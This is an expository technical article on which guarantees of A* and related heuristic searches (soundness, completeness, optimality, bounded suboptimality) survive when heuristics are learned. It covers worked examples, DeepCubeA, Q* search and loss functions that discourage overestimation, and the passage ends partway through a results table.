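# What optimality and completeness guarantees survive when search heuristics are learned

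## Heuristic search and the four guarantees at stake

Heuristic search algorithms look for a sequence of actions that leads from a start to a goal, using an estimate of the remaining cost, called the heuristic, to choose where to look next. Road routing, sliding-tile puzzles, Rubik's Cube and much of automated planning are problems of this kind. The best-known heuristic search algorithm is A* (read "A star"). *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced A* and proved that it returns a cheapest solution if the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost.

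For a long time people wrote heuristics by hand, or computed them from a simplified version of the problem, and could often prove that the condition held. Now they often train heuristics instead, and a trained model usually has no such proof. How much this matters depends on the guarantee, because each textbook guarantee has its own premises.

### One small state space, three searches

A state space consists of the states a problem can be in and the actions that lead from one to another, each at a cost. It is usually too large to write down, so a search program works from a start state, a successor function that returns every state one action away along with the action's cost, and a goal test. Expanding a state means generating all its successors. The states generated but not yet expanded form the frontier, which many papers call the OPEN list. States already expanded are closed.

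For a state n, g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost from n to a goal. Their sum, f(n) = g(n) + h(n), is the estimated cost of a solution through n. The true remaining cost is h*(n), and the cost of a cheapest solution is C*.

| State | Actions and their costs | h | h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (start) | to A: 2, to B: 2, to D: 1 | 5 | 6 |
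| A | to C: 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | to C: 3, to G: 7 | 3 | 5 |
| C | to G: 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | to E: 1 | 6 | 10 |
| E | to G: 9 | 5 | 9 |
| G (goal) | none | 0 | 0 |

The cheapest solution here is S–A–C–G, so C* = 6. The program can compute h but has no access to the last column.

Uniform-cost search, greedy best-first search, and A* all repeatedly pick the frontier state with the lowest score, stop if it is a goal, and otherwise expand it. They differ only in the score, which is g for uniform-cost search, h for greedy best-first search, and f for A*.

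A* expands S first, which adds A to the frontier at f = 2 + 4 = 6, B at 2 + 3 = 5 and D at 1 + 6 = 7. B has the lowest f, so A* expands it next, adding C at 5 + 2 = 7 and the goal at 9 + 0 = 9. A* has now generated a solution but does not stop, because A still has a lower f than the goal. Expanding A reveals a shorter path to C, which lowers C's f to 4 + 2 = 6. Expanding C then lowers the goal's f to 6, and A* selects the goal.

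| Search | Score | Order of expansion | Cost of the path returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost | g | S, D, A, B, E, C | 6 |
| Greedy best-first | h | S, B | 9 |
| A* | g + h | S, B, A, C | 6 |

Ties go to the state with the earlier letter. Uniform-cost search is A* with h = 0 everywhere, and it expands every state except the goal. Greedy search expands the fewest states but returns the path with the highest total edge weight, because its score ignores edge weights, including the 7 on the last step.

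### Four guarantees

A search is sound if it returns only real solutions, meaning that every action in the returned path exists in the state space and the last state passes the goal test. All three searches above are sound, including greedy search, whose path is suboptimal but still valid.

Completeness means that the search finds a solution whenever one exists. It puts no limit on the cost of that solution or on how long the search takes.

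An optimal search returns a solution of cost C*. A weaker guarantee, often more useful in practice, is bounded suboptimality, which means the solution costs at most w times C* for a factor w fixed in advance. Greedy search doesn't guarantee this for any w. Its solution on this graph costs 1.5 times C*, but if the action from B to G cost 700 instead of 7, greedy search would still take it, for a total of 702, and every heuristic value would still be admissible.

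The last guarantee is a bound on search effort, usually counted in expansions. In a finite space, a search that expands each state at most once needs no more expansions than there are states. That limit is about 4 × 10^19 for Rubik's Cube, so useful bounds depend on something smaller than the whole space.

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael also proved that, under a condition called consistency (defined in the section on reopening below), any algorithm that guarantees lowest-cost paths and has no more information than A* must expand every state that A* expands, leaving ties aside. For example, B has an f of 5, below the true optimum of 6, so the heuristic does not exclude a solution of cost 5 through B. An algorithm that never expands B cannot rule that solution out. The theorem does not limit how many states A* expands.

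These guarantees also differ in how easily an outsider can check them once the search has finished. Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026), in *A\*, with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans*, point out that the usual plan validators can confirm that a plan runs and reaches the goal, but not that it is optimal. No single plan can show that a problem has no solution, either. Proving optimality or unsolvability requires a more elaborate certificate, which is a record that an independent program can use to check the result.

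### Why A* is optimal when the heuristic is admissible

A heuristic is admissible if h(n) ≤ h*(n) for every state n. Admissibility makes A* optimal because, until the search ends, the frontier contains a state on an optimal path with f no greater than C*.

On any lowest-cost solution path, a state is settled once A* has expanded it with g equal to the true lowest cost of reaching it. The term comes from *A Formalism for Optimal Search with Dynamic Heuristics* (Christen, Pommerening and colleagues, 2025), which gives a slightly cleaner version of the argument than the original. While the search is still running, the goal at the end of the path is not settled, because selecting it would have ended the search. So the path has a first unsettled state, n.

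This n is in the frontier with an exact g. If n is the start, the search has not yet taken a step and g(n) = 0. Otherwise the state just before n on the path is settled, so A* has expanded that state at its cheapest cost and generated n at its cheapest cost. By then, n had entered the frontier with the exact g. It is still there, because A* removes a state from the frontier only by expanding it, and expanding n with that g would have settled it.

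Now bring in the heuristic:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n) ≤ g(n) + h*(n) = C*

The inequality holds because the heuristic is admissible, and the final equality holds because n lies on an optimal path and g(n) is exact. Suppose A* were about to select a goal t with g(t) > C*. Then f(t) ≥ g(t) > C* ≥ f(n), so n has the lower score and A* selects n instead. The first goal A* selects therefore cannot be suboptimal. In the worked example, when the goal was in the frontier with a score of 9, A* selected A first because its score was exactly 6.

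We still need to show that A* stops. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael assume that every action costs at least some δ > 0. Then any state more than C*/δ steps from the start has g above C*, so A* never expands it while n is available. If each state has finitely many successors, only finitely many states lie within that distance, and A* can reopen each only finitely often.

The proof uses admissibility only for states on one cheapest path, so an overestimate elsewhere cannot raise the cost of the answer. It also relies on the fact that a running search always leaves some state on that path unsettled. The 1968 argument assumed a version of this fact without stating it. Behnke and colleagues discovered the assumption when they produced the first fully formal proof of A*'s correctness, in the proof assistant Lean, and had to state and prove it separately.

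### Consistency, and when closed states must reopen

Admissibility is awkward to verify directly, since h*(n) depends on every path from n to a goal. Consistency is a local condition: for every action from n to n′ with cost c, h(n) ≤ c + h(n′). The estimate may fall along an action, but by no more than the action costs. A heuristic is goal-aware if it is 0 at every goal. Together the two properties imply admissibility. Follow a cheapest path from n to a goal, with action costs c₁, c₂, …, cₖ through states n₁, n₂, …, nₖ, and apply consistency at each step:

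h(n) ≤ c₁ + h(n₁) ≤ c₁ + c₂ + h(n₂) ≤ … ≤ c₁ + … + cₖ + h(nₖ) = h*(n) + 0

*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) relies on this when it has language models write heuristics along with machine-checked proofs. Each proof obligation then concerns a single state or action.

An admissible heuristic can be inconsistent. If h(C) in the example is lowered from 2 to 0, the heuristic is still admissible, but A has an estimate of 4 and its successor C, only 2 away, has an estimate of 0. A* expands S and B as before. C is now in the frontier at f = 5 + 0 = 5, ahead of A at 6, so A* expands C by the higher-cost route and generates the goal at cost 7. It then expands A and finds a path to C of cost 4, but C is already closed. If A* reopens C, putting it back in the frontier and expanding it again, the goal's cost drops to 6, which is optimal. If A* leaves C closed, it returns a path of cost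 7.

The optimality proof relies on this step at the point where n "entered the frontier with the right g", but a consistent heuristic makes the step unnecessary. Suppose A* is about to expand a state n that it reached by a suboptimal path. By the same argument as before, some state m on an optimal path to n is in the frontier with an exact g. Consistency along the rest of that path gives h(m) ≤ (cost from m to n) + h(n), so f(m) is at most the lowest cost of reaching n plus h(n). That is less than f(n), so A* expands m first.

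Skipping the reopening saves time but can reduce solution quality. *Worst-Case Solution Quality Analysis When Not Re-Expanding Nodes in Best-First Search* (Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer) showed that the loss is at most the total inconsistency along an optimal path. An action's inconsistency is the amount by which the drop in h exceeds the action's cost. In the altered example, only the action from A to C is inconsistent, by 4 − 2 − 0 = 2, so the bound is 2, and the actual loss was 1.

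With reopening, A* can re-expand states exponentially many times in the worst case. This result gave inconsistent heuristics a bad reputation, which Felner, Zahavi and colleagues consider undeserved. Their paper, *Inconsistent Heuristics in Theory and Practice*, shows that the blow-up occurs only in contrived graphs whose action costs grow exponentially with graph size, and that a well-chosen inconsistent heuristic often reduces search effort.

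Inconsistency is hard to avoid in trained models. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael observed that consistency tends to fail when the estimate depends on something that varies between states independently of the problem, such as a random variable. A neural network's error behaves much like this, since it can be high at one state and low at its neighbour.

A heuristic may change while the search is running, for instance because it keeps learning. Christen and colleagues prove that A* remains optimal as long as every version of the heuristic that can arise is admissible. They also show by example that A* may still have to reopen a state, even if the heuristic is consistent throughout and its values never fall. A* can avoid such reopenings by re-evaluating each state when removing it from the frontier and putting it back if its estimate has risen.

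### What each guarantee rests on

Soundness does not depend on the heuristic. The search adds a state to the frontier only if the successor function returned it, and it returns a solution only when the goal test succeeds. Behnke and colleagues prove soundness and completeness for depth-first, breadth-first, Dijkstra's (uniform-cost) and A* search from the same six invariants, which are properties that every expansion preserves. One is that each visited state other than the start has a recorded predecessor with a real edge between them. None of the six involves a heuristic, and only the theorem that A* is optimal assumes admissibility. With a purely random heuristic, A* would be slow and its solutions suboptimal, but every path it returned would still be valid.

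Plans are guaranteed to be sound only to the extent that the successor function and the goal test are correct. Pereira and colleagues caution that their guarantees apply to the formal model of the task, so an inaccurate model can still yield plans that are unsafe or suboptimal in the real system. Some researchers also have language models write the successor function and the goal test, which makes soundness depend on the language models' output.

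Completeness depends mostly on the state space and on how the search keeps track of states. In a finite space, a search that keeps every generated state and eventually expands each one will find a goal if one is reachable, regardless of the order of expansion. The heuristic can break this guarantee only by causing the search to discard states, as many implementations do when h is infinite. Discarding these states is guaranteed to preserve completeness only if the heuristic is safe, meaning that it returns infinity only for states from which no goal is reachable. If it wrongly returns infinity for a state on the only route to the goal, the search will not find a solution.

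Search can fail more easily in infinite spaces. Stein, Lettmann and Hagen (2021) give several small counterexamples in *Search Theory*, including an endless path whose actions cost 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The total never reaches 1, so a search guided only by cost can follow this path forever and never reach a goal of cost 1. A cycle with negative total cost and a state with infinitely many successors also make A* fail. Greedy best-first search fails even more easily because its score leaves out g, so it can follow an endless path of promising-looking states however much the path costs.

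A perfect heuristic does not guarantee completeness either. *How Good is Perfect?* (Yousefi, Schmautz and colleagues, 2025) studies hierarchical planning, where a planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones, on the domains of a recent international competition. In more than half of these domains, A* without a list of visited states is incomplete even when h = h*. Using such a list and no heuristic gives better termination guarantees.

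General bounds on search effort are loose when they ignore the quality of the heuristic. Pereira and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that their A* finishes if its iteration budget exceeds N(N + 1) + 1, where N is the number of possible states and every action costs one. For a space the size of Rubik's Cube, that is roughly 2 × 10^39 iterations. Only the heuristic's guidance can make search feasible at such sizes, which is why people want better heuristics than they can write by hand.

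### Where learning enters

The standard untrained alternative is the pattern database, a table of exact goal distances in a simplified version of the problem. Felner and colleagues illustrate it on the 15-puzzle by tracking tiles 2, 3, 6 and 7 and ignoring the rest. A breadth-first search backwards from the goal fills the table with the distance for every placement of those four tiles, and the program looks up the current placement during the main search. The value cannot overestimate the distance to the goal in the full puzzle, because any full solution also moves those four tiles to their goal positions.

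Memory limits how much of a problem a heuristic table can cover. A table for the eight corner pieces of Rubik's Cube has 8! × 3^7 entries, about 88 million, and contains nothing about the edge pieces. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, write that researchers train heuristics instead because good ones are hard to design for complex problems and deep learning has done very well on similar tasks. The idea is older than A*. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, who introduced A*, cite Arthur Samuel's machine-learning studies of checkers among heuristic methods that generally could not guarantee an optimal solution.

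A search can use a trained model in three places. The most direct is the cost estimate, where the model predicts h and A* runs unchanged. Such a model can guide the search much better than a hand-written formula, but it will typically overestimate the remaining cost for some states.

A model can also learn a ranking, which orders states by how promising they are without estimating cost. Futuhi and Sturtevant note that the order h induces on the states is all that affects which one greedy best-first search expands, so n states allow at most n! different behaviours, and doubling every value has no effect. A* is more sensitive because it adds h to g. It behaves identically under two heuristics if they agree on the difference between every pair of states, so adding 10 to every estimate, including the goal's, has no effect, but doubling them can change its behaviour. Training for order rather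 than cost therefore suits greedy search, since the model doesn't need to be accurate about a quantity the search never uses.

The remaining option is a policy, a model that assigns a probability to each action in a state. A program can follow the policy step by step without a frontier, which takes very little computation when the policy is good, or it can use the probabilities to decide which parts of the space to search first.

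The choice among these designs determines some of the guarantees before training starts. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) compares them, using language models to write the guidance as programs. Search with a model-written value function (a cost estimate) is sound and complete. Executing a model-written policy is sound but not complete, and asking a model to write out a plan is neither. Search with the value functions solved at least 30 problems in every domain but two, though its total across domains was lower. Adding the policies to that complete search always did at least as well as using the value functions alone.

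## What A* loses when its heuristic overestimates

A learned heuristic will usually overestimate the remaining cost from some states, and the proof that A* returns an optimal solution then no longer applies. How far the solution's cost can exceed the optimum depends on how large the overestimates are and where they occur.

Suppose two routes lead from S to the goal G. The route through A costs 2 + 2 and the route through B costs 3 + 3, so C* = 4. The heuristic is exact at B, where h(B) = 3, and is 0 at G. The true remaining cost from A is 2, but the model estimates 5. After expanding S, A* has A in the frontier at f = 2 + 5 = 7 and B at f = 3 + 3 = 6. It expands B, which adds G at f = 6. Because this is lower than A's 7, A* selects G next and returns a solution that costs 2 more than the cheapest.

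An overestimate makes A* return a suboptimal solution only if it pushes the cheapest route behind a more expensive one. Suppose the model now estimates 3.5 for A. A enters the frontier at 5.5, A* expands it before B, and the goal enters at 4. A* still returns the cheapest solution, even though the estimate for A is 75% too high.

### The largest overestimate bounds the loss

Futuhi and Sturtevant prove that if A* can reopen closed states, the excess cost is at most the largest overestimate on an optimal path. Let C be the cost of the returned solution and P any optimal path. If h is 0 at the goal, then

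C − C* ≤ max over v in P of [h(v) − h*(v)]

The proof starts from the same fact as the optimality proof: until the search ends, the frontier contains a state n on the optimal path with an exact g, whatever the heuristic. When A* selects a goal t, it prefers t to n, so f(t) ≤ f(n). Since h(t) = 0,

C ≤ g(t) ≤ g(n) + h(n) = g(n) + h*(n) + [h(n) − h*(n)] = C* + [h(n) − h*(n)]

The overestimate at n is at most the largest on the path, which gives the bound. (C can be below g(t) if A* has since lowered g for an earlier state on the path.) Futuhi and Sturtevant prove that n exists by induction on the number of expansions, but they skip the case where the next state on the path is already closed with an exact g. Taking n to be the first unsettled state avoids this gap.

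In the example with h(A) = 5, the bound is 5 − 2 = 3 and the actual excess is 2. If the route through B cost 6.9 and h(B) were still exact, A* would return that route, and the excess would be 2.9. So no smaller bound that depends only on the largest overestimate holds in general.

The same inequality also helps prove completeness. Let e be the largest overestimate on the path, or 0 if there is none. While n is in the frontier, A* expands no state with a score above C* + e. So if estimates are never negative and no infinite estimate causes the search to discard a state, the earlier argument that A* stops still works with C* + e in place of C*.

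### Reopening and the older bound

The older bound that Valenzano and colleagues use for A* without reopening, the total inconsistency along an optimal path, also applies to inadmissible heuristics. The total leaves out the first action on the path because A* always expands the start with an exact g. Sakaue and Oki (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search*, showed that the bound also holds with reopening, but in that case the largest overestimate gives a bound at least as tight. Along the path from a state v to the goal, each action's inconsistency is at least the drop in h minus the action's cost. These inconsistencies sum to at least h(v) − h*(v), so no overestimate after the start can exceed the total inconsistency.

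An example path from Valenzano and colleagues separates the two bounds:

| State | Cost of next action | h | h* | h − h* | Inconsistency of next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n0 (start) | 2 | 18 | 19 | −1 | 2 |
| n1 | 1 | 14 | 17 | −3 | 2 |
| n2 | 9 | 11 | 16 | −5 | 0 |
| n3 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| n4 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| n5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n6 (goal) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

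The path costs 19. The inconsistencies after the first action add up to 6, and the largest overestimate is 4. Suppose the graph also has two detours, one from n0 to n2 at a cost of 4.9 and one from n3 to the goal at a cost of 10.9. A* expands n2 by the first detour, at f = 4.9 + 11 = 15.9, before it expands n1, at f = 16. Without reopening, it never corrects the extra 1.9 in the cost of reaching n2. It then takes the second detour and returns a solution of cost 24.8, which is 5.8 above the optimum.

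With reopening, A* expands n1, finds the cheaper path to n2 and expands n2 again. It then reaches n3 at its true cost of 12, but the heuristic overestimates the remaining cost from n4, which enters the frontier at 23. The goal enters at 22.9, so A* returns a solution 3.9 above the optimum. Each version comes within 0.2 of its bound.

Without reopening, A* can return a solution that costs much more than the optimal one, even if the heuristic is admissible. Valenzano and colleagues construct graphs in which the optimal path has k unit-cost actions, for even k, but A* returns a solution costing almost k(k + 2)/4. For k = 20, that is nearly 110. With reopening, A* would return a solution of cost 20.

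### What the bound requires of a model

As in the optimality proof, overestimates away from the optimal path do not affect the bound. Underestimates can slow the search but do not increase the bound. If there are several optimal paths, the bound holds for each, so small overestimates along any one of them are enough to keep the bound small.

The bound also shows when overestimates are harmless. If every suboptimal solution has a cost at least Δ above the optimal cost, overestimates below Δ on an optimal path cannot cause A* to return a suboptimal solution. On Rubik's Cube, with each quarter turn counted as one move, the solutions from a given position are either all even in length or all odd. Any suboptimal solution is therefore at least two moves longer than the shortest, so a model that overestimates by less than two moves along one shortest path still leads A* to a shortest solution.

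A low average error gives no such assurance. Suppose the two-route example is part of a space of a million states and the model is exact everywhere except at A. Its average error is 0.000003, but A* still returns a solution whose path cost is 50% above the optimum. Longer paths are also more likely to contain an overestimate. If a model overestimated at 1% of states, independently, about 18% of 20-state paths would contain at least one.

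To compute the bound for a particular problem, a program would need h* along an optimal path, and then it would not need to search. The sum of inconsistencies does not involve h*, but it is also taken along an optimal path, which the program has not yet found. A proof that the model never overestimates by more than some e would be enough to give a bound. But anyone with such a proof could subtract e from every estimate, replace negative results with 0 and have an admissible heuristic.

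Researchers can instead estimate the bound from problems they have already solved. Sakaue and Oki average the total inconsistency over N sampled problems. With high probability, the expected excess cost on new problems from the same distribution is at most this average plus a correction that shrinks roughly as √(n/N), where n is the number of states. Futuhi and Sturtevant prove a similar result for the largest overestimate. In their setting the graph and the goal are fixed, so each problem is defined by its start state and there are at most n problems. The correction becomes small only when the sample is larger than the number of possible problems. They also derive bounds for neural networks that depend mainly on the network's width and depth, which suit large state spaces better. All these results concern the average over a distribution, so a particular problem can still be much worse.

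### Weighted A* and the factor w

The loss can also be expressed as a ratio. Suppose h(n) ≤ w · h*(n) along an optimal path, for some w ≥ 1. The inequality from the proof then becomes

C ≤ g(n) + w · h*(n) ≤ w · [g(n) + h*(n)] = w · C*

Weighted A*, which Ira Pohl introduced in 1970, deliberately overestimates by scoring states with g(n) + w · h(n), where h is admissible. Since h ≤ h*, the weighted estimate is at most w · h*, so the solution costs at most w times the optimum. A larger w makes the search favour states that look close to the goal and often reduces the number of expansions. In the two-route example, admissible estimates of 2 for A and 1.2 for B become 5 and 3 at w = 2.5, the same values that made A* return the higher-cost route. That route's cost of 6 is 1.5 times the optimum, within the guaranteed factor of 2.5.

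Valenzano and colleagues tested weighted A* on 35,360 pathfinding problems on grid maps with 40% random obstacles. At w = 10 with reopening, it made 3.28 times as many expansions as ordinary A*, and 91% of them were repeats. Without reopening, it made 0.30 times as many as ordinary A*, but the average solution cost rose from 12% to 18% above the optimum. The bound of w times the optimum still holds without reopening if the unweighted heuristic is consistent, as it was here, but that bound allows solutions up to 900% above the optimum. The bound based on the sum of inconsistencies allowed 475%. Both bounds are far above the actual loss because a bad case needs long detours in particular places, and these maps rarely have them.

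A learned, inadmissible heuristic loses the factor w because the derivation starts from h ≤ h*. If the model can overestimate by up to e on an optimal path, the weighted estimate is at most w · h* + w · e, and the guarantee weakens to

C ≤ w · C* + w · e

Weighting the heuristic by w also multiplies the model's overestimate by w. Suppose again that h(A) = 5 and h(B) = 3, with w = 2, and let the action from B to the goal cost 8. A enters the frontier at 2 + 10 = 12 and B at 3 + 6 = 9. A* expands B and returns a solution of cost 11, which is 2.75 times the optimum. An admissible heuristic would guarantee a factor of at most 2. The weaker bound allows 8 + 6 = 14, but a user who doesn't know e cannot compute it.

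### DeepCubeA

In *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, Agostinelli, McAleer and Shmakov (2019) combined weighted A* with a learned heuristic in a system called DeepCubeA. They trained a neural network to estimate the number of moves to the solved cube without giving it any solved examples. They generated each training state by scrambling the solved cube with between 1 and 30 random moves. The training target for a state was one move plus the lowest current estimate among its successors, with the goal's estimate fixed at 0. Estimates therefore became accurate near the goal first, then gradually farther away.

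A second copy of the network computed the targets to keep them stable. The program updated this copy only when the training error fell below a threshold. Training took 36 hours and covered 10 billion examples. The loss was mean squared error, which penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally.

DeepCubeA scored states by λg + h with λ = 0.6. Dividing by λ leaves the order of states unchanged, so this is weighted A* with w = 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A neural network evaluates states faster in large batches than one at a time, so in each round DeepCubeA took the 10,000 best states from the frontier and evaluated all their successors together. Batching complicates the guarantee even for an admissible heuristic, because a goal in the batch may not have the lowest score in the frontier. To preserve the guarantee, a batch search has to continue until no frontier state scores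 lower than the best solution found.

DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 randomly scrambled test cubes. Its solution was a shortest one in 60.3% of cases, two moves too long in 36.4% and four moves too long in 3.3%. The authors also compared it with optimal solvers based on pattern databases, on the cube and on sliding-tile puzzles:

| Test problems | DeepCubeA's solutions that were shortest | Mean length, DeepCubeA / optimal | Mean time, DeepCubeA / optimal solver |
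|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube, random scrambles | 60.3% | 21.50 / 20.67 | 24.2 s / 2.2 s |
| Rubik's Cube, three positions furthest from solved | 100% | 26 / 26 | 18.8 s / 13,561 s |
| 15-puzzle, random scrambles | 99.4% | 52.03 / 52.02 | 10.3 s / 0.002 s |
| 15-puzzle, 17 positions furthest from solved | 17.65% | 82.82 / 80 | 69.4 s / 1.0 s |
| 24-puzzle, random scrambles | 96.98% | 89.49 / 89.41 | 19.3 s / 4,240 s |

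The optimal solver for the cube needed 182 GB of tables and expert knowledge of the puzzle's mathematics, while DeepCubeA's network took up 0.06 GB. On ordinary scrambles the optimal solver was still faster, and its solutions were guaranteed to be shortest. The two 15-puzzle rows show that the success rate on random problems is a poor predictor of the rate on the hardest ones. No optimal solver was fast enough for comparison on the 35-puzzle and the 48-puzzle, so the paper could not report how many of DeepCubeA's solutions were shortest.

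Agostinelli and colleagues also measured the network's overestimates on 100,000 cubes whose true distances they had computed. The network did not overestimate for 66.8% of the cubes, and its estimate was at most one move too high for 97.4%. If it overestimated by no more than one move along an entire shortest path, the weakened bound would be (C* + 1)/0.6 for a search that expands states one at a time, which allows 35 moves for a cube 20 moves from solved. DeepCubeA's solutions were never more than four moves too long in the test, but this does not follow from any theorem.

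In another experiment, the authors trained the same kind of network directly on the true distances. It was more accurate than DeepCubeA's network on cubes scrambled 20 or more times, but greedy search with it did worse on cubes scrambled fewer than 20 times. The authors suspect the network overestimated the distances of these easier positions.

### Q* search and after

DeepCubeA has to generate and evaluate every successor of each state it expands, which takes a lot of computation when there are many actions. In *A\* Search Without Expansions*, Agostinelli, Shmakov and colleagues (2021) changed the network so that one evaluation of a state returns, for every action, the action's cost plus the estimated remaining cost from the resulting state. The frontier holds state-action pairs, and the search generates a successor only when it selects the corresponding pair. They first called this method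 AQ\* and later Q\* search.

Researchers tested Q* search on Rubik's Cube by adding sequences of two or three turns as single actions, which raised the number of actions from 12 to 1,884. They projected that, at the original batch size, training DeepCubeA's network on the largest version would take 347 days, compared with 2.7 days for their own. On that version, Q* search also found solutions up to 129 times faster than DeepCubeA. With the original 12 actions, solution quality was almost the same, with a best average length of 21.529 moves for Q* search and 21.493 for DeepCubeA.

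The new scores require an extra condition for optimality. In *Q\* Search*, Agostinelli, Shperberg and colleagues (2024) prove that the method returns a cheapest solution if the network never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal through an action and never underestimates the cost of the action itself. The second requirement matters at the last step, because the search stops when it selects an action that leads to the goal, and it ranks that action by the network's value, not its real cost. If the network gives a value of 1 to a final action that costs 10, the search can stop there while a cheaper solution remains in the frontier.

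*Beyond Single-Step Updates* (Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg, 2026) changes the training targets instead. DeepCubeA's targets add one known action cost to an estimate of the remaining cost, so an error in a neighbouring state's estimate carries into the target. The new method runs a short search from each training state and sets the target to the lowest sum of path cost and estimated remaining cost among the states at the edge of that search. In one example, a state is three moves from the goal, but its best neighbour has an estimate of 5, so the one-step target is 6. The short search reaches the goal and gives the correct value of 3. The paper reports more efficient training and faster, more reliable search, but the heuristic still has no proof of admissibility.

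Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2021), some of whom worked on DeepCubeA, tried to remove the overestimates after training. In *Obtaining Approximately Admissible Heuristic Functions through Deep Reinforcement Learning and A\* Search*, they corrected a trained heuristic until it was admissible in over 99.99% of the cases they checked on the 15-puzzle and the 24-puzzle. With the corrected heuristic, the search found a shortest solution to every test problem. The remaining cases, fewer than 0.01%, still rule out a guarantee, because a single large overestimate on the only optimal path can make A* miss it.

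## Training a heuristic not to overestimate

DeepCubeA's training penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, although only overestimates can make A* return a suboptimal solution. Several researchers have therefore changed the training so that networks tend to underestimate. This makes overestimates rare but doesn't eliminate them. A program can find and correct the rest only if it can check every state the heuristic distinguishes.

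### Likely-admissible heuristics

In 2004 Marco Ernandes and Marco Gori proposed requiring a heuristic to be admissible only with some probability. Marom and Rosman (2020), in *Utilising Uncertainty for Efficient Learning of Likely-Admissible Heuristics*, define a heuristic as likely-admissible at level α if P(h(s) ≤ h*(s)) = α for every state s. Only overestimates on an optimal path can make the search miss an optimal solution, so the chance of finding one is at least α^L if that path has L steps.

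This number shrinks quickly as solutions get longer. Shortest solutions to random 15-puzzles average about 52 moves, and 0.99^52 is about 0.59. Guaranteeing a 95% chance would require an α of about 0.999.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that errors at different states are independent. Neighbouring states give a network nearly the same input, so its errors on them tend to occur together. Without the assumption, the guaranteed probability of no overestimate is only 1 − L(1 − α), because the probability of at least one overestimate is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. For L = 52 steps, this bound is 0.48 when α = 0.99, but it is below zero when α = 0.98 and so provides no guarantee.

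In Marom and Rosman's method, the probability α describes the model's uncertainty. The trained network itself is a fixed function, so at any given state it either overestimates or doesn't. It predicts a normal distribution for the remaining cost, and the search uses a low quantile of that distribution as its estimate. With a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 2, α = 0.95 gives an estimate of 30 − 1.645 × 2, or about 26.7. To generate training problems, the program walks backwards from the goal until the network's uncertainty passes a threshold, so the problems get harder as the network learns.

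On the 15-puzzle, this came close to the results of earlier methods that trained on optimal solutions. But the definition of a likely-admissible heuristic requires optimal training data, and this program trained on its own solutions, which may be longer than optimal. Marom and Rosman acknowledge that their heuristic is therefore not formally likely-admissible.

### Losses that penalise overestimates

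An asymmetric loss penalizes an overestimate more than an underestimate of the same size. In *Compressing Pattern Databases with Learning* (2008), Samadi, Siabani and colleagues multiplied each error E (the prediction minus the true value) by a + 1/(1 + e^(−bE)) before squaring it. They chose the constants a and b by experiment. For positive b, the multiplier approaches a for large underestimates and a + 1 for large overestimates. This reduced the number of overestimates by three quarters. They also report that an earlier 15-puzzle network, biased towards admissibility, had returned suboptimal solutions in about half of cases.

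A finite penalty on overestimates can't rule them out. Suppose two equally common states have remaining costs of 6 and 10, but the network gives both the same prediction. Minimising mean squared error makes that prediction 8. If the loss multiplies squared overestimates by 100, the best prediction h minimises (10 − h)² + 100(h − 6)², which gives about 6.04, still too high for the first state.

Futuhi and Sturtevant turn the problem into classification. When every action costs one, the remaining cost is a whole number, so the network can assign a probability p_k to each possible value k, and the search uses the most probable one. Ordinary cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is −log p_t, where t is the correct value. It ignores how the remaining probability is divided between values above and below t. Their Cross-Entropy Admissibility (CEA) loss for one state is

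−log [ Σ (k/t)^β · p_k, summed over k = 1, …, t ] − η · log p_t

The sum in the first term includes only the probability on values up to t, so moving probability above t raises the loss. The weight (k/t)^β is 1 at the correct value and falls as k gets smaller, so the network can't minimize the loss by giving very low estimates. A small β penalizes underestimates only slightly, and a larger β pushes estimates up towards t. The second term is ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by a small η, and it concentrates the distribution on the correct value. The loss is lowest when p_t = 1 for every state.

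For example, let t = 8 and suppose two networks each put probability 0.6 on 8. The first puts the remaining 0.4 on 7, and the second puts it on 9. Ordinary cross-entropy is 0.51 for both. With β = 1 and η = 0.01, the CEA loss is 0.06 for the first and 0.52 for the second.

Training starts at β = 1 and η = 0.1. Whenever the loss and the overestimation rate both stop improving, Futuhi and Sturtevant lower the two parameters, which reduces overestimates but makes the heuristic less accurate.

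### Results on Rubik's Cube

Futuhi and Sturtevant trained networks to reproduce pattern databases for Rubik's Cube in much less memory. Training states came from the complete database, so the network didn't need to generalise to a larger space. If its values never exceed those in the database, it is admissible for the whole cube. They compared the network with one trained on ordinary cross-entropy and with a compressed database of about the same size. The compressed database merges groups of entries and keeps the lowest value in each, so it cannot overestimate.

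One of the four networks learned only how far the six-edge table exceeds a smaller four-edge table. The search then adds the four-edge value to the network's output. Futuhi and Sturtevant did this because about 87% of the entries in the six-edge table are 7 or 8, and a network that favours those values will overestimate many of the others.

| Pattern (original average, size) | Heuristic | Average value | Overestimation rate | Entries too high, about | Size (MB) |
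|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners (8.76, 44 MB) | CEA | 8.76 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 26 | 1.89 |
| | Cross-entropy | 8.76 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 176,000 | 1.89 |
| | Compressed table | 6.84 | 0 | 0 | 1.91 |
| 7 edges (8.51, 255 MB) | CEA | 7.45 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,200 | 3.75 |
| | Cross-entropy | 8.44 | 1.4 × 10⁻² | 7.2 million | 3.75 |
| | Compressed table | 6.83 | 0 | 0 | 3.65 |
| 6 edges (7.65, 21 MB) | CEA | 6.92 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,800 | 1.95 |
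| | Cross-entropy | 7.46 | 9 × 10⁻² | 3.8 million | 1.95 |
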